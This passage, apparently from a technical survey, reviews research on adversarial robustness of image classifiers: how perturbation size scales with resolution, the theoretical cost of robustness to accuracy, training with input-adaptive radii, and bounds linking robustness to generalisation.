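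Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a larger experiment on images with real detail. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures labelled by which of ten generators had made them (ResynthDB). They shrank every image to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each collection and width, they combined four network designs with four training regimes: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two kinds of image clean-up before classification. This gave 192 networks, each handling one image size.

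They first estimated how localised the classes are by fitting a box around each class and writing its volume as e^(−λn). The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at a width of 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels. Because λ rises with resolution, the volume shrinks faster than exponentially as pixels are added. Even with λ = 0.8, the cube theorem gives no information unless a perturbation changes a typical value by about half the full brightness range.

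The boxes do not show that the classes are separate. A box around the whole VegSeed collection had a λ of 2.31 at 96 pixels, which means that much of the localisation comes from features that all the photographs share. The estimate also relied on about 100 altered copies of each of the 300 photographs in a class, which may cover much less than the full variety of seeds. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that measuring the separation between the real class distributions is generally intractable.

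They then attacked the networks and recorded the mean squared change per value enough to fool a network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest widths. Multiplying it by the number of values and taking the square root gives an L2 distance.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | L2 distance, 64 pixels | L2 distance, 400 pixels |
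|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of about 6 to 23, so the attacks became harder to see. The L2 distances rose by less than a factor of three, while the distance between two typical images rises by a factor of about six. For some undefended networks, the L2 distance fell instead. On ResynthDB, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16 for an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

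Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The number of pixels does not seem to force the decline, because a classifier for 256-pixel images could replace each 4 by 4 block with its average and pass the result to a network trained at 64 pixels. Averaging shortens any L2 perturbation at least fourfold, so an attacker would need one at least four times as long. The larger image has 16 times as many values, so the mean squared change would be no smaller than at 64 pixels. On Food-30 it would be about 0.0003, allowing for slight differences between methods of shrinking images, compared with 0.000087 for the most robust network tested at 256 pixels.

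Shrinking the images would reduce accuracy somewhat, since the networks for small images were typically less accurate on unaltered images. The loss could be large for ResynthDB, where a network may have to recognise a generator from faint traces in the fine detail. The change needed to fool a network also fell most steeply for ResynthDB.

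## What does one fixed radius for every input cost in accuracy?

Robust accuracy at a fixed radius r requires every input to keep its correct label within distance r, however close it is to another class. Maximising it can move the decision boundary or remove a class region, and either change can cause errors on unperturbed inputs. Zhang and colleagues quantify this loss of accuracy for two-label tasks, including those in which the same input can carry either label.

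### Excess risk and boundary mass

The ordinary excess risk of a classifier is its error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier. Its adversarial excess risk is its adversarial risk, the probability that some perturbation of size r or less yields a wrong label, minus the Bayes classifier's ordinary error. For every classifier and every distribution, Zhang and colleagues prove that

½ (ordinary excess risk + boundary mass) ≤ adversarial excess risk ≤ ordinary excess risk + boundary mass.

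The proof considers one input x at a time. Let p be the probability of the likelier label at x, so the Bayes classifier errs there with probability 1 − p. If the classifier gives a single label throughout the ball of radius r around x, an attack has no effect, so the adversarial excess equals the ordinary excess. If the ball contains both labels, the attacker can always move x to a point where the classifier gives the wrong label, so the adversarial excess at x is 1 − (1 − p) = p. The ordinary excess is 0 if the classifier gives x the likelier label and 2p − 1 if not. Adding 1 for the boundary mass gives 1 or 2p. Both are at least p, and half of either is at most p. Averaging over all inputs gives the two inequalities.

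Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability of label 1 at x is x itself. The Bayes classifier switches from label 0 to label 1 at 0.5 and has an error of 0.25. If an attacker can move each input by up to r, the classifier fails on every input within r of 0.5, a share of 2r. On the remaining inputs it makes only its ordinary errors, which add up to (0.5 − r)². Its adversarial risk is therefore 2r + (0.5 − r)² = 0.25 + r + r². A classifier that always gives the same label has an adversarial risk of 0.5 at every radius.

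| Radius r | Boundary mass of the threshold at 0.5 | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of a constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.3025 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.5 |

At r = 0.1, the threshold classifier has an adversarial excess of 0.11, which is between half and all of its boundary mass. It has the same robust accuracy as a classifier that ignores its input when r + r² = 0.25, at a radius of about 0.207. At larger radii, the classifier that ignores its input has the higher robust accuracy.

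No other classifier beats both the threshold at 0.5 and the constant classifiers. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, derives a condition for the best boundaries in one dimension. Suppose label 0 lies to the left of a boundary point a and label 1 to the right. Moving a slightly to the right exposes the label-1 inputs at a + r to attack and protects the label-0 inputs at a − r. At the best position these effects cancel, so label 1 is as common at a + r as label 0 is at a − r. In the example this means a + r = 1 − (a − r), which gives a = 0.5 for every r, so the best classifier can have no other boundary.

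### Keeping or erasing a boundary

The optimal boundary in the example stays where it is as r grows, and then disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that a similar choice arises wherever the likelier label changes. Suppose that along one direction, label 1 is likelier on a stretch of width h and label 0 on a neighbouring stretch of the same width, and that the probabilities there differ from ½ by about h^β. The exponent β describes how smoothly the label probability varies. When β is 1, the probability changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, and when β is ½, at most in proportion to the square root of that distance, which allows sharper changes over short distances.

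A classifier that gives both stretches the same label is wrong on one of them. Its ordinary excess risk is about the width times the difference in probability, h × h^β = h^(β+1). A classifier that keeps both labels has a boundary within the two stretches, with a boundary mass of about r. The sum of excess risk and boundary mass is therefore at least about the smaller of h^(β+1) and r. Using one label gives the smaller sum when the stretches are narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)), which is √r when β is 1.

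The total depends on how many such stretches the distribution contains. Zhang and colleagues limit this number with an exponent α: the share of inputs whose label probability lies within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α. (They call α the margin exponent, but it concerns label probabilities and not distances.) A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. For the worst distribution that meets these conditions, the cost of the attack is of the order of

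- r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ is below 1
- r log(e/r) when αβ is exactly 1 and β is above 1
- r in the remaining cases.

For β = 1 and α = ½, the first formula gives r^(3/4). If r = 0.0001 and constants are ignored, the stretches that are barely worth keeping are √r = 0.01 wide. At most 0.01^½, or 10 per cent, of inputs can be that ambiguous, so there can be up to ten such stretches. Each reduces accuracy by r, so ten reduce it by 0.001, which is ten times r. In the earlier example, α and β are both 1 and the labels switch only once, so the loss in accuracy is proportional to r.

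With n training examples, the best achievable adversarial excess risk is the error added by the attack plus an estimation error that shrinks as n grows. The error added by the attack remains even if the distribution is known, so more data cannot reduce it. If the label probability is smoother in some directions than in others, the estimation error depends on a kind of average smoothness, but the error added by the attack depends only on the least smooth direction, so extra smoothness in other directions doesn't reduce it.

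These rates assume that the density of inputs is at least some positive constant throughout the domain, so every boundary passes through regions where inputs occur, and the attack reduces accuracy there. For r-separated data, the attack can leave accuracy unchanged, because the boundary mass can be zero.

Zhang and colleagues also consider a classifier whose ordinary excess risk must stay below a limit. For β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.0001, and again ignoring constants and estimation error, a limit of one in a million gives an excess risk from the attack of 0.01. Giving up a little more ordinary accuracy, by raising the limit to one in a thousand, reduces this tenfold to 0.001, and raising the limit further brings no gain. The advantage is often smaller with finite data. If r shrinks as 1/√n, a classifier with the best possible ordinary rate has an adversarial excess risk larger by a factor of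 about n^(1/24), which is only 1.8 for a million examples.

In a simulation with 400 examples, the researchers compared choosing the amount of smoothing by error on unperturbed validation data with choosing it by error under attack. At larger radii, choosing by error under attack modestly raised the ordinary excess risk but kept the boundary mass much lower. They also tested their method on 569 breast tumours, each described by three measurements of cell nuclei. Its error, averaged over attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, was 6.35 per cent, compared with 6.79 per cent for an adversarially trained neural network. The difference is small, and the data had only three measurements per tumour, whereas an image has thousands of values.

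### How far the best boundary moves

If the optimal robust classifier still has a decision boundary, that boundary usually stays close to the Bayes boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound the distance between the class regions of an optimal robust classifier and those of the Bayes classifier in any bounded part of the input space. For a fixed radius r, the distance is at most order r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most order √r if it has corners. The theorem covers two classes and every norm. It assumes that the Bayes classifier is unique and that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

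The decomposition of Zhang and colleagues suggests why corners matter. In two dimensions, cutting off a corner of size h shortens the boundary by about h, which lowers the boundary mass by about rh. The corner has an area of about h², and the label probabilities there differ from ½ by at most about h, so cutting it off adds about h³ to the ordinary excess risk. The cut lowers the sum of the two as long as h³ is below rh, which holds for h up to about √r. Pushing a smooth boundary inwards shortens it much less. This rounding of corners is consistent with pseudo-certified robustness, which also rules out sharp corners.

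An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order r^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and r = 8/255, this is about 0.999, which is too close to 1 to be informative. The powers of r in the new bounds don't depend on d, although the constant in front typically grows with it. In high dimensions, the version for finite data needs far more examples than anyone could collect, because it requires at least r^(−1.5d) of them, which is 10¹⁵ for r = 0.1 and d = 10.

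A small shift in the threshold lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly. In the example with uniform inputs, moving the threshold by δ raises the ordinary error by δ², because the inputs it passes over are almost equally likely to have either label. Large losses occur when one class's region disappears and the classifier gives every input the same label. In one of Frank's examples, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and label 1 is twice as common as label 0. The Bayes classifier switches labels at 1/3 and has an error of 22.2 per cent. As r grows, the best robust threshold moves by r/3. By r = 0.225 this has raised the ordinary error by 0.14 percentage points, but beyond that radius the optimal robust classifier always predicts 1 and has an ordinary error of 33.3 per cent.

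Several classifiers can also be equally robust but differ in accuracy. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and label 1 has probability ¼ to the left of 0 and ¾ to the right. For any r up to 1/3, every threshold between −r and r has the same, minimum adversarial risk. The threshold at 0 also has the Bayes error of 25 per cent, so choosing it avoids any loss of accuracy, whereas at r = 1/3 the outermost thresholds have an error of 33.3 per cent.

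The boundary can also move further than r. Suppose the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with the same centre, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with 2. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs within 1.36 of the centre to the narrow class. For r = 0.5, Frank's formula extends this distance to 2.35, a shift of almost 2r. By contrast, if the curves have equal widths but different centres, the threshold stays at the midpoint until r reaches half the distance between the centres, so robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy up to that point.

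### Ceilings calculated from overlapping classes

When the same input can carry different labels, the Bayes error limits accuracy, and therefore also robust accuracy, which can't be higher. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) tries to derive a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy for a fixed radius. It averages each class's density over the perturbation ball, which makes the classes overlap more. It then counts every input within that radius of the new decision boundary as an error, and adds the error from label uncertainty elsewhere.

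For CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 2/255, the calculated ceiling on certified robust accuracy is 67.49 per cent. The best certified robust accuracy rose from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023. On an artificial task with two crescent-shaped classes, the ceiling was 85.72 per cent. Certified training, which optimises a network for provable robustness, raised certified accuracy on this task from about 79 to 84.24 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.23 to 89.66 per cent.

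The CIFAR-10 ceiling is probably too low. The best network in Bunzel's comparison had a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent at 8/255, four times the perturbation size used for the ceiling. That score comes from attacks, so it may overstate the true value, but it would have to be almost 8 points too high for the true value to be as low as the ceiling. The class densities behind the ceiling had to be estimated by placing a smooth bump on each example, which in 3,072 dimensions can create overlap between classes that does not exist.

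The formula also fails as a limit on all classifiers. In the uniform example with r = 0.3, it gives an upper limit of about 35 per cent, but a constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 50 per cent. The formula is based on a fixed boundary, whereas a constant classifier has no boundary.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) describes a limit on robust accuracy that holds for every classifier. Each example gets a score of at most 1, and if an attacker can move a group of examples, all from different classes, to one common point, their scores may add up to at most 1. The largest average score these rules allow is the best achievable robust accuracy. The calculation allows classifiers that give probabilities instead of a single label, which can only raise the limit. For a finite set of examples,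 a computer can solve the problem without estimating any densities. The paper also extends the method from error rates to other measures of loss, including cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training.

On r-separated data, no such group exists at radii below r, so every example can score 1. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used this kind of calculation and found no unavoidable error on standard datasets at the usual perturbation sizes. That result covers only the images in those datasets, not every image the same sources could produce.

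### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers who disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy also disagree about overlap. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues used a constructed distribution to argue that robustness can reduce accuracy. As Yang and colleagues describe the distribution, one feature equals the label, +1 or −1, except for occasional flips. Every other feature is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean is slightly above zero for one label and equally far below zero for the other.

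Suppose the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, and there are 1,000 weak features with means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, because their random errors largely cancel. But an L-infinity perturbation of 0.2 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any perturbation below 1, but its accuracy is only 95 per cent.

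Every classifier faces this choice. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input have the same distribution as those of a genuine −1 input. Only the strong feature differs, and it is +1 for 95 per cent of the attacked inputs and 5 per cent of the genuine −1 inputs. Any set of inputs is therefore at most 19 times as probable under attack as among genuine −1 inputs. If a classifier wrongly answers +1 on 0.1 per cent of genuine −1 inputs, it can correctly answer +1 on at most 1.9 per cent of the attacked inputs. This calculation uses no property of the classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers.

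Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes do not overlap in this way. Gaussian features can take any value under either label, so the constructed distribution is not r-separated for any positive r. The image datasets they measured are separated, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on them. They therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, in particular their poor generalisation.

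Both mathematical results are correct, and the disagreement is about which assumption fits real images. The evidence favours Yang and colleagues for most photographs at the usual perturbation sizes, but not all. Their measurements use one label per image, so they do not capture uncertainty about the label. When people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images received more than one label, according to the 2024 paper on Bayes errors. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people no longer recognised the original class in some images altered by 8/255. For those images, keeping the original label at a fixed radius conflicts with human judgement even though the dataset is separated.

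The set of allowed classifiers also matters. Morris and colleagues cite a task from Nakkiran on which no linear classifier has both low ordinary risk and low robust risk. Nakkiran attributes this to the classifiers being too simple. A straight boundary may be unable to pass through a winding gap between two classes that a flexible boundary could follow. The theorem of Morris and colleagues allows every possible classifier, which removes this source of conflict, but it doesn't show that a network of practical size, trained on a practical amount of data, would find the right boundary.

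### Radii that depend on the input

A fixed radius can be too large for one input and too small for another. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the second problem with four points. Two lie at (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) and have different labels, so they cannot both have a radius above 0.1. The other two, at (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), also have different labels but are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for r = 0.1, but it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9). A boundary halfway between the points on the right would give each of them a radius of about 0.55, but this would not increase robust accuracy at r = 0.1.

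Choosing r slightly too large can sharply reduce ordinary accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner use the boundary mass of the Bayes classifier to guide the choice. If it is at most ε at radius r, every optimal robust classifier has an ordinary error within ε of the Bayes error. But they also prove that for some distributions, a slightly larger r makes the optimal robust classifier differ from the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs. For example, suppose half the data lie at 0 with label A and half at 1 with label B. At r = 0.49, a threshold at 0.5 has perfect ordinary and robust accuracy. At r = 0.51, no classifier can be robustly right at both points, so one that always answers A is optimal for robust accuracy, even though its ordinary error is 50 per cent. A threshold at 0.6 has the same robust accuracy and makes no ordinary errors, but the fixed-radius criterion doesn't distinguish between the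 two.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri require the label to stay constant over a region that depends on the data. Their neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, described earlier, labels empty space by the nearest data region. Around an input x in the data, the label must stay the same at every point closer to x than to any input where the other label is at least as likely. In the uniform example, the region for x = 0.7 extends down to 0.6, halfway to the boundary, and up to 1. For x = 0.501, it extends down only to 0.5005.

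They prove that this classifier is correct and meets its requirement as often as the Bayes classifier is correct. In the example, that is 75 per cent of the time, compared with a robust accuracy of 64 per cent at a fixed radius of 0.1. They also prove that no classifier with the Bayes accuracy can satisfy strictly larger requirements everywhere. The trade-off disappears because the requirement shrinks to zero at the boundary. Both calculations use the same classifier, a threshold at 0.5, so the input 0.501 is just as easy to attack in either.

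Learning such a classifier takes more averaging than ordinary accuracy does. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the k closest training examples. For its accuracy to approach the Bayes accuracy as the number of examples n grows, k must grow without limit but more slowly than n. To meet the variable requirement as well, k must also grow faster than log n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that slower growth fails on the uniform distribution used above, because the classifier must be right throughout a neighbourhood and not only at a typical point. The chance that k neighbours produce a wrong majority falls exponentially with k, but there are about n groups of neighbours, and a single wrong majority mislabels a small region.

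In an experiment on artificial circular data with 20 per cent wrong labels, one method that meets the paper's conditions approached the maximum accuracy of 80 per cent under robustness requirements of several sizes. A method that violates the conditions reached good ordinary accuracy but did worse as the requirement grew. The experiment had only three trials of 20 points each.

This requirement, like the adaptive loss of Chowdhury and Urner, depends on the unknown Bayes classifier. They therefore propose a substitute that uses only the training data. For each example, they measure the distance to the nearest example with a different label, and require the label to be constant in a ball around the example whose radius is a fraction c of that distance. If c is at most ½, balls with different labels cannot overlap. They then add random points from each ball to the training data, with the label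 of the ball's centre.

They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these points still approaches perfect accuracy when every input has one correct label. The number of examples in the theorem grows with 3^d × d^(d/2), which is about six billion in ten dimensions before other factors. For images, the rule also gives too large a radius, because the true boundary can be much closer than the nearest photograph of another class. On CIFAR-10, c = ½ gives an average L-infinity radius of about 61/255, but people sometimes stop recognising the original class at 8/255.

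### Training with a separate radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, use the network to set a radius for each training image. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs every image by up to the same size. They argue that this is infeasible on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and show a bird that a perturbation of that size makes look something like a deer. Yang and colleagues found no test image that close to a training image of another class, so training on such altered birds would not make the network misclassify real deer in the test set. The altered picture can still be a poor training example of a bird.

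The method stores a radius for each image and updates it on every pass through the training data:

1. Attack the image with a perturbation slightly larger than its stored radius. If the network still gives the correct label, take the larger radius.
2. If that fails, attack it at the stored radius. If the network gives the correct label, keep that radius.
3. If that fails too, take a slightly smaller radius.
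4. Average the result with the stored radius, so that it changes gradually, and train on an image perturbed by up to the new radius.

If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, the method trains on that image without a perturbation. An untrained network gets almost everything wrong, which would drive the radii towards zero, so training starts with a fixed radius for about ten passes. The table compares this method with fixed-radius training. Robust accuracy is measured at a radius of 8/255 under a 1,000-step attack.

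| Data and network | Accuracy, fixed radius | Accuracy, adaptive radii | Robust accuracy, fixed radius | Robust accuracy, adaptive radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

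Accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, while robust accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Training with a smaller fixed radius also raises accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues compared their method with fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive networks had a better combination of accuracy and robustness than any of the fixed-radius networks.

The fixed radius reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, where it was 16/255. For the largest network, adaptive radii raised accuracy from 57.26 to 67.44 per cent and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.75 to 59.28 per cent. However, robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 40.40 to 27.85 per cent, because the adaptive method had used smaller radii for images on which the fixed-radius network was partly robust.

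That result points to a weakness in using the network to set each image's radius. An image may receive a small radius because the true boundary is close, or because the network's boundary is in the wrong place. Balaji and colleagues report that images with small radii often look ambiguous and visibly change class at 16/255, so the radii carry some information about the true boundary, but they don't show which cause applies to a given image.

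Their robustness figures also depend on one family of attacks. MMA, a related method by Ding and colleagues, is designed to maximise each image's distance to the decision boundary. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under a 20-step attack of the kind Balaji and colleagues used, MMA had a robust accuracy of 57.12 per cent, slightly above the 56.12 per cent of standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, MMA fell to 44.52 per cent and standard training only to 51.92 per cent. The weaker attack had missed many small adversarial perturbations and so overstated MMA's radii.

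Fakorede and colleagues set each image's radius with a formula instead of a search. They take the probability the network gives the correct class, subtract the highest probability it gives any wrong class, and use a radius of e^(α × difference) × 8/255, where α is a constant. With their α of 0.58, the radius ranges from about 4.5/255 for a confidently misclassified image to 14.3/255 for a confidently correct one. The network first trains for 80 passes at a radius of 4/255.

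On the same CIFAR-10 test, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92 to 54.16 per cent and ordinary accuracy from 86.21 to 86.82 per cent. Accuracy and robustness can therefore improve together at a fixed test radius, so standard adversarial training had not reached the limit set by the data. But robust accuracy rose by only about two points, and a network's confidence does not reliably measure how far an image is from the true boundary.

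## Do classifiers with larger radii generalise better?

Training for a fixed radius can lower accuracy, but small radii around training examples can be a sign of memorising, which is a reason to expect accurate classifiers to have large ones. In the earlier example, the data lie only from 0 to 1 (label A) and from 3 to 4 (label B). Suppose there are 100 training examples of each label, and a classifier outputs A only within 0.0001 of a training example labelled A, and B everywhere else. It labels all 200 examples correctly, but the stretches where it outputs A cover at most 2 per cent of the interval from 0 to 1, so it mislabels at least 98 per cent of new A inputs. A threshold at 2 also labels every training example correctly, gives each of them a radius of at least 1, and makes no errors on new inputs.

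### Cells on which the loss barely changes

Xu and Mannor (2010) formalise this contrast as a theorem in *Robustness and Generalization*. They divide the set of all input-label pairs into K cells before training. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, for every training set, the trained classifier's loss on each training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other pair in the same cell. The loss can be any bounded measure of error, such as 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one.

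The theorem bounds the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new inputs minus the average loss on the training examples. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) summarises the upper bound as scaling with ε + √(K/n), where n is the number of training examples. The ε term allows for the difference in loss between a new input and a training example in the same cell. The √(K/n) term allows for chance differences in how training examples and new inputs are spread across cells, so that a cell with 2 per cent of the training examples may receive 3 per cent of the new inputs. With 50,000 examples and 500 cells, √(K/n) is 0.1.

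ε is zero if every training example has a radius of at least r, every cell is narrower than r, and all the pairs in a cell have the same correct label. A new input in the same cell as a training example is then less than r away from it, so the classifier gives both the same label and is either right about both or wrong about both. For the threshold at 2, one cell per class is enough. The memorising classifier needs cells about 0.0001 wide, so there are 10,000 between 0 and 1, and 100 training examples leave at least 99 per cent of them empty.

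Xu and Mannor fix these cells before they see any data and require the loss to be nearly constant on each occupied cell. A class region is different because it depends on the trained classifier and can contain both correctly and wrongly labelled inputs. A single class region may also contain thousands of cells. Because the cells are fixed in advance, Xu and Mannor note that their proof does not extend directly to nearest-neighbour methods, for which the natural cells depend on the training examples.

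The number of cells is the main difficulty for images. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) explains that the number of cells comes from a covering number, the number of small sets needed to cover the space. Cells with a width of 8/255 divide each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into about 32 intervals, which gives more than 10^4,600 cells, compared with only 50,000 training images. The bound is then far above 1, so it is uninformative unless the photographs occupy so small a part of the space that vastly fewer cells cover them.

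The theorem also works in only one direction. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalise well without coming from a robust algorithm. Xu and Mannor proved that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation, but only as the amount of data goes to infinity. A small generalisation gap also does not guarantee high accuracy. A constant classifier has an infinite radius at every input, but it is about equally inaccurate on training and new inputs, so its gap is almost zero.

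### Average margins and the number of parameters

von Berg and colleagues replace the cells with a single number, class stability. For a classifier f with two labels, its class stability S(f) is the average L2 margin of an input drawn from the distribution. They ask how well a set of classifiers with high stability could fit meaningless labels. If some classifier in the set can match almost any sequence of coin tosses, then a good fit to the real training labels is poor evidence of accuracy on new inputs. The Rademacher complexity measures this ability. It is near 1 if the set can match any coin tosses and near 0 if it can do little better than chance. With high probability, the generalisation gap of every classifier in the set is at most this complexity plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n.

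Their bound needs an assumption about the data called isoperimetry, a form of the concentration that makes radii small in high dimensions. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the probability that its value differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the dimension and c is a constant. Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere satisfy this. For a finite set F of classifiers whose stability is above S, and under mild conditions on the domain and the class regions, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

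- 1/√n
- (√c/S) × √(log|F|/(nd))
- 2exp(−dS²/(8c)).

Here log|F| must be at least n, and it roughly corresponds to the number of parameters p. For example, if each parameter can take 1,000 values, log|F| is 6.9p. Doubling the stability halves the middle term, so a set twice as stable can have four times as many parameters without changing that term.

In the proof, von Berg and colleagues write the classifier as the sign of an input's distance from the boundary, with distances positive on one side and negative on the other. They replace the jump between labels with a ramp that rises over a distance of about S. Because the ramp changes slowly, isoperimetry keeps it close to its average on most inputs, and a nearly constant function cannot match coin tosses. The ramp differs from the classifier only near the boundary, and the third term limits the probability that an input falls there.

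A corollary, which they call a law of robustness, concerns networks that fit noisy labels. Let R* be the lowest true error of any classifier in the set, and suppose a classifier's training error is at least ε below R*. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong and a network has a training error of 1 per cent, for example, ε can be 0.09. If R* is at least ε and n is large enough, then with high probability the classifier's stability is less than the larger of

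(a/ε) × √(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) × log(2a/ε)),

where a is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With about as many parameters as training examples, the limit is of order √(c/d), which is small in high dimensions. For the limit to stay the same size as the dimension grows, p must be of order nd, the number of examples times the dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 that product is about 154 million, although the unknown constants prevent any exact prediction.

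The corollary does not apply when some classifier in the set makes no errors, because R* is then zero. The earlier square cut at x₁ = 0.5 has a perfect classifier with a single parameter and an average margin of 0.25. Classifiers need many parameters when they fit wrong labels, which puts small islands of one label inside the region of the other.

Isoperimetry alone also limits stability. The Gaussian calculation in the section on high dimension shows that no classifier that divides standard Gaussian inputs equally between two labels has an average margin above 0.80, however many parameters it has. Rescaling the inputs to a typical length of 1 changes this limit to 0.80/√d, which is of the same order as the limit for p = n, so more parameters cannot make such a classifier much more stable. The corollary is more informative when the data form separate clusters, each isoperimetric by itself.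 Von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends to such mixtures.

The average margin can be high even when many inputs have small radii. If half of all inputs have a radius of 0.02 and the other half a radius of 2, the average is 1.01, but robust accuracy for perturbations up to 0.1 is at most 50 per cent. Under isoperimetry, at most a fraction exp(−dS²/(8c)) of inputs have a margin below half the average margin S. This bound is 0.0004 per cent if S is ten times √(c/d), but 88 per cent if S equals √(c/d). In a mixture, one cluster can lie close to the boundary while another, far from it, keeps the average high.

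### Wider networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test the theory, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared had a training accuracy of at least 99 per cent. They estimated each test image's margin with several L2 attacks of size up to 2, and repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

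On CIFAR-10, average margin and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off. Weight norms, an older predictor of generalisation, did not track accuracy as closely. But the fully connected networks reached only about 50 per cent test accuracy, so even those with the largest average margins misclassified about half of the new images. The widest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters, a quarter of nd, so these CIFAR-10 experiments do not show what happens once p reaches nd.

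Some of the results depended on how long the networks trained. On MNIST, the average margin of the eight-layer networks at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the widest needed only two, and further training enlarges margins even after a network labels the data correctly. When every network trained for seven passes, the average margin rose with width throughout. On artificial Gaussian data with a large variance, the average margin eventually fell as the networks became wider.

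The attacks succeeded on more than 90 per cent of images. Von Berg and colleagues recorded a margin of 2 for the rest, which is too low if no adversarial example lies within that distance. They call the averages conservative lower bounds, but the averages could be too high, because the attacks may have overstated the margins of the images they succeeded on.

### Robustness on training data and on new data

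In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved the first general law of robustness, for models that output a number instead of a label. The law sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of a model that fits noisy data. They left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, which means that a model with low loss under attack on the training data also has low loss under attack on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) links the law to robust generalisation for squared error.

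Suppose random noise in the outputs gives every model an expected squared error of at least σ² on new data. If an attacker moves a training input by up to ρ, the model's output changes by at most Lρ, so its training loss under attack is at most

(√(ordinary training loss) + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, an ordinary training loss of 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the training loss under attack is at most 0.09. The loss under attack on new data is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth model that has fitted the noise therefore looks robust on its training data but does much worse on new data. Lowering L increases the guaranteed gap, because it reduces the upper bound on the training loss under attack and leaves the lower bound on new data unchanged.

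More and colleagues then derive how large L must be for a set of models to contain one with such a gap. Over all models with a given Lipschitz constant, L must be at least of order n^(1/d), regardless of the attack size ρ. If only models with a small loss under attack are considered, the lower bound on L depends on ρ. Neither result is informative for images. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.0035, barely above its value of 1 for a single example, and the second bound applies only if a constant times n^(−1/d) is smaller than the amount of overfitting. The paper has no experiments.

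### Predicting accuracy from distances to the boundary

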